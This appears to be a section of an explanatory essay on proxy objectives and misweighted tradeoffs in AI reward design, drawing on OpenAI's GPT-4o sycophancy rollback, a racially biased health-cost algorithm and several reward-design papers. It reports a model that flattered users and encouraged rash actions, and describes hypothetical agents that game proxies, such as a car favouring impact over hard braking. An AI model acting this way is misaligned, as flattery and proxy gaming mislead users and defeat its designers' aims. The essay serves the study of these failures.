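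| Adversarial | Landlords learn how assistants rank flats and place the map pin at the far end of the garden. |

Suppose the landlords' pins reduce the difference in noise predicted by the full range of distance from 10 decibels to 3. That range is now worth $30 a month to the tenant. An assistant that still values it at $100 gives distance more than three times the weight it should, although that weight was originally correct.

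An agent that agrees with human judgments in most cases can still choose a disastrous outcome when it searches for the highest score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches as two trains approach. People assign a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning only one, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three arrangements but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash.

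With more switches, the one wrong value would be a far smaller share of the total, but a powerful enough agent would still find it. If someone asked the agent to rate a randomly chosen arrangement, the flaw would almost never show.

Cross and colleagues also prove a version for a world that varies continuously. For any test of average agreement that doesn't require a perfect match, some value function passes the test but leads to the worst possible outcome when an agent pursues it without limit. They construct such a function by adding a very thin spike of high value at the state people like least. They concede that the function is not particularly natural and that the proof doesn't show how often training would produce one.

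### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act rashly. The company finished releasing the update on April 25. By that Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to the problem, and on Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

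OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI says the signals and their relative weights determine how the finished model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining the flattery. It also says user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

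A small example shows how this could happen if the signals add up as in the additive model. A user asks whether her business plan is sound, and the plan has a serious flaw. The scores and weights are invented because OpenAI's account contains none.

| | Primary signal | Predicted approval | Total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
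| Answer that praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The primary signal scores the honest answer higher in both cases, but training would still push the model toward praise once approval has more than a third of the weight.

OpenAI's account fits two explanations of what went wrong. The weight on approval may have been too high from the start, because a thumbs-up is only loosely connected with good advice. Or the weight may have suited the earlier model's answers. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up may have become less informative after training had raised the score by making answers more agreeable. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with different weights on approval and see whether even a small weight produced flattery after enough training.

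OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness to the training. In a small user trial, the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The model did well on these measures, as a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when trial results look good.

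An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback for the model's sycophancy and says the company will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to what OpenAI wants for its users, but it is still a proxy, because a person can remain satisfied for months with an assistant that never tells her about the flaw in her plan.

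### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

A proxy can do serious harm even without this pressure. Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted what patients' care would cost, as a proxy for which patients had the greatest health needs.

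The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was unequal access to care, so the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540).

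The implied weight worked for the environment minister because a given level of the proxy should predict the same outcome for every option. That condition fails here, since a cost of $8,000 predicted more illness in a Black patient than in a White one. The algorithm ranked patients by predicted cost alone, so any positive weight on cost would have given the same ranking. The designers had to change what the algorithm predicted.

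HealthExec reported that the researchers retrained the algorithm on a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group in October 2019 and told it to show that its algorithm, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it.

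The case also shows why ordinary checks can miss a bad proxy. Cost is easy to measure, and the algorithm predicted it well. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity test would have approved the algorithm for this reason. An analyst who compares several possible targets has a better chance of catching the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs in the same case, and reports that its method could identify the biased target with a sample of only 1,024 patients.

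### The right attributes with the wrong tradeoffs

Even if a developer avoids such proxies and gives an agent accurate measures of everything people care about, the agent can still do badly if it trades those things off at the wrong rates. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It has reliable data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and it tries to increase both. Expensive ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals.

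The options below are invented. The owner values one point of satisfaction at 20 meals, but training has left the agent with a rate of 5 meals per point.

| Ingredients | Meals | Satisfaction (0 to 10) | Owner's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest | 40 | 9 | 220 | 85 |
| Good | 100 | 7 | 240 | 135 |
| Cheap | 150 | 3 | 210 | 165 |
| Cheapest | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Good, with some waste | 90 | 5 | 190 | 115 |

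The first four options are efficient, which means that no other option is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. The agent picks the cheapest ingredients, which is the efficient option the owner likes least. She would prefer even the wasteful kitchen to that option.

The theorem generalizes this. Let L₁ to Lₙ be the attributes, and let people value a state of the world x at U(L₁(x), ..., Lₙ(x)). The agent uses a different function, V(L₁(x), ..., Lₙ(x)). Both functions are continuous and rise whenever any attribute rises. Cross and colleagues call V a "tradeoff proxy", although none of its attributes need be a proxy in the decision analyst's sense. Let η be any level of human value below the best attainable. They prove that some V drives human value to η or lower, as the agent's power to optimize grows without limit, if and only if some efficient state is worth η or less to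 people.

An agent of this kind might therefore bring about the worst of the efficient options, but if it is powerful enough, it won't choose an inefficient one. In the restaurant, it would never both serve no meals and leave customers unhappy. Reaching the worst possible state requires an unusual set of options, in which no other option is better or worse than that state on every attribute at once.

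In Neth's happiness and beauty example, the proxy omitted beauty. The theorem instead covers proxies that include every attribute, which Neth had said also deserve study.

The theorem assumes that the set of feasible attribute levels is bounded and that the agent optimizes without limit. It therefore doesn't cover designs such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few percent of actions instead of always taking the top one. Most importantly, it assumes that training guarantees only that the agent's objective increases with each attribute, with no limit on how wrong the rates can be.

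That last assumption makes the theorem more alarming than many practical cases warrant. In the table, the agent makes the owner's preferred choice at any rate between 12.5 and 30 meals per point, so she doesn't need to know her rate exactly. But an error like carrying over a weight could easily put the rate outside those limits. The theorem also shows only that a harmful V exists. Cross and colleagues note that estimating how likely one is would require a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce.

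### Deriving a reward from fundamental objectives

Decision analysts have long worked with tradeoff rates, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) applies their methods to reinforcement learning. It starts from Keeney's advice to settle the objectives first. Its procedure turns a description of a task into a reward function that is a weighted sum of measured outcomes.

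The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. For a self-driving car, "avoid traffic" leads to the fundamental objective of minimizing time, and "drive safely" leads to minimizing collisions. The designer then finds something measurable for each fundamental objective. Shi and Knox measure time by trip duration, cost in dollars, collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), and passenger discomfort by a satisfaction rating. They call all of these proxies, but in decision analysts' terms, duration and dollars are natural attributes and peak acceleration is a proxy.

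The next step reduces the list. The designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which and assigns each variable a measurement cost. A variable counts as covered if the designer includes it, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set that covers every variable of interest.

For the tenant's assistant, the diagram might show that bedroom noise depends on traffic, distance from the road and the windows. If those three are easier to measure than noise, the algorithm replaces noise with them. This is reasonable if the diagram is complete, but even a complete diagram shows only which factors affect noise, not how much. The weight on distance depends on how many decibels an extra 100 meters removes, and the diagram doesn't include that number. If the designer forgot a cause, such as a bar downstairs, the reward omits it.

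Finally, the designer finds the weights by asking someone to choose between imaginary trips. The reward is w·x, where x lists the outcomes of a trip and w lists their weights. If the person prefers trip A to trip B, then w·(x_A − x_B) must be at least zero, which rules out some possible weights. The algorithm picks each question so that the answer rules out a large part of the remaining possibilities. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of outcomes.

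Asking for choices between specific outcomes is better than asking how important each one is, because every question contains definite amounts. But where the outcome is a proxy, the procedure seems to invite proxy bias again. Suppose that lowering peak acceleration from 4 to 2 meters per second squared prevents one collision in every 100,000 trips. A passenger values avoiding a collision at $20,000 and her time at 40 cents a minute. The smoother trip is worth 20 cents to her, or half a minute. Asked to choose between a jerky trip of 20 minutes and a smooth one of 25, she may think of safety and pick the smooth one. She has then paid $2 for something worth 20 cents. (The example leaves out her comfort, which has its own measure.)

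The procedure would not detect this bias. Each question covers something that earlier answers leave open, so no later answer can contradict them. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, and it does save effort when errors are random. But the 1987 experiment detected the bias through such contradictions. If the passenger overweights acceleration in every answer, the procedure will efficiently settle on consistent weights that give acceleration too much importance.

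A car that pursues the reward could then also weaken the link between peak acceleration and safety. Braking hard to avoid a pedestrian produces a high peak acceleration, and hitting the pedestrian may slow the car less abruptly. Shi and Knox recognize that agents can game proxies, and recommend using a varied set so that an agent can't raise them all without doing roughly what the designer wants. That should help here if one of the measures counts collisions. But a varied set also gives the passenger several measures of safety to weight, which may encourage splitting bias.

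The framework could include a better remedy with little change. The designer can already edit the imaginary trips before showing them, for example by rounding the numbers. She could show the expected number of collisions instead of peak acceleration, then calculate the weight on acceleration from the passenger's answers. The paper reports no experiments, so we don't know how large the bias would be or how well the rest of the procedure works with real people.

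### Objectives that users can edit

A tenant is unlikely to answer a long series of questions before looking for a flat. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Poppins, a system in which a language model guesses the user's objectives from what is on her screen. Poppins gives each objective a name, a short description and a weight from 1 to 10 for its estimated importance, then uses the top one to guide its help. The user can select another objective, edit the wording, add her own or delete one.

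In an online study, 205 people uploaded screenshots of tasks they might want help with. For each task, they saw three objectives inferred by a model, in random order, and could choose the most important or write their own. They chose an inferred objective 97.8% of the time. They picked the model's highest-weighted objective in 42.9% of cases and the other two in 29.5% and 25.4%. Lam and colleagues caution that the 97.8% is not a measure of accuracy, since picking an objective takes less effort than writing one.

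The suggestions may still help people, as the master list of objectives helped the business students choosing a school. One participant in a separate session said that the system had shown her a goal she needed but hadn't known about. The risk is that someone offered the goal "find a flat far from main roads" may accept it without asking why distance matters.

The tenant can edit that objective to "find a flat that is quiet at night". Zhou and colleagues distinguish pursuing the wrong objective for the situation from badly estimating a proxy for the right one. Editable objectives mainly address the first problem. After the tenant's correction, the assistant still has to judge how quiet a flat is from whatever the listings contain.

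The weights from 1 to 10 don't help with that judgment, because they rate importance without accounting for how much the options differ. This does little harm in Poppins, where the weights only decide which objective the system tries first. An assistant that used them to trade quiet against rent would need to know how many decibels and dollars separate the flats. Lam and colleagues asked whether the inferred objectives were accurate and useful, but didn't test how people or models weight proxies. An assistant could guard against the tenant's original mistake by showing the expected noise beside each distance, with a line such as "the flat farthest from the road costs $200 more and is probably 10 decibels quieter", and letting her edit the forecast if she knows the street.
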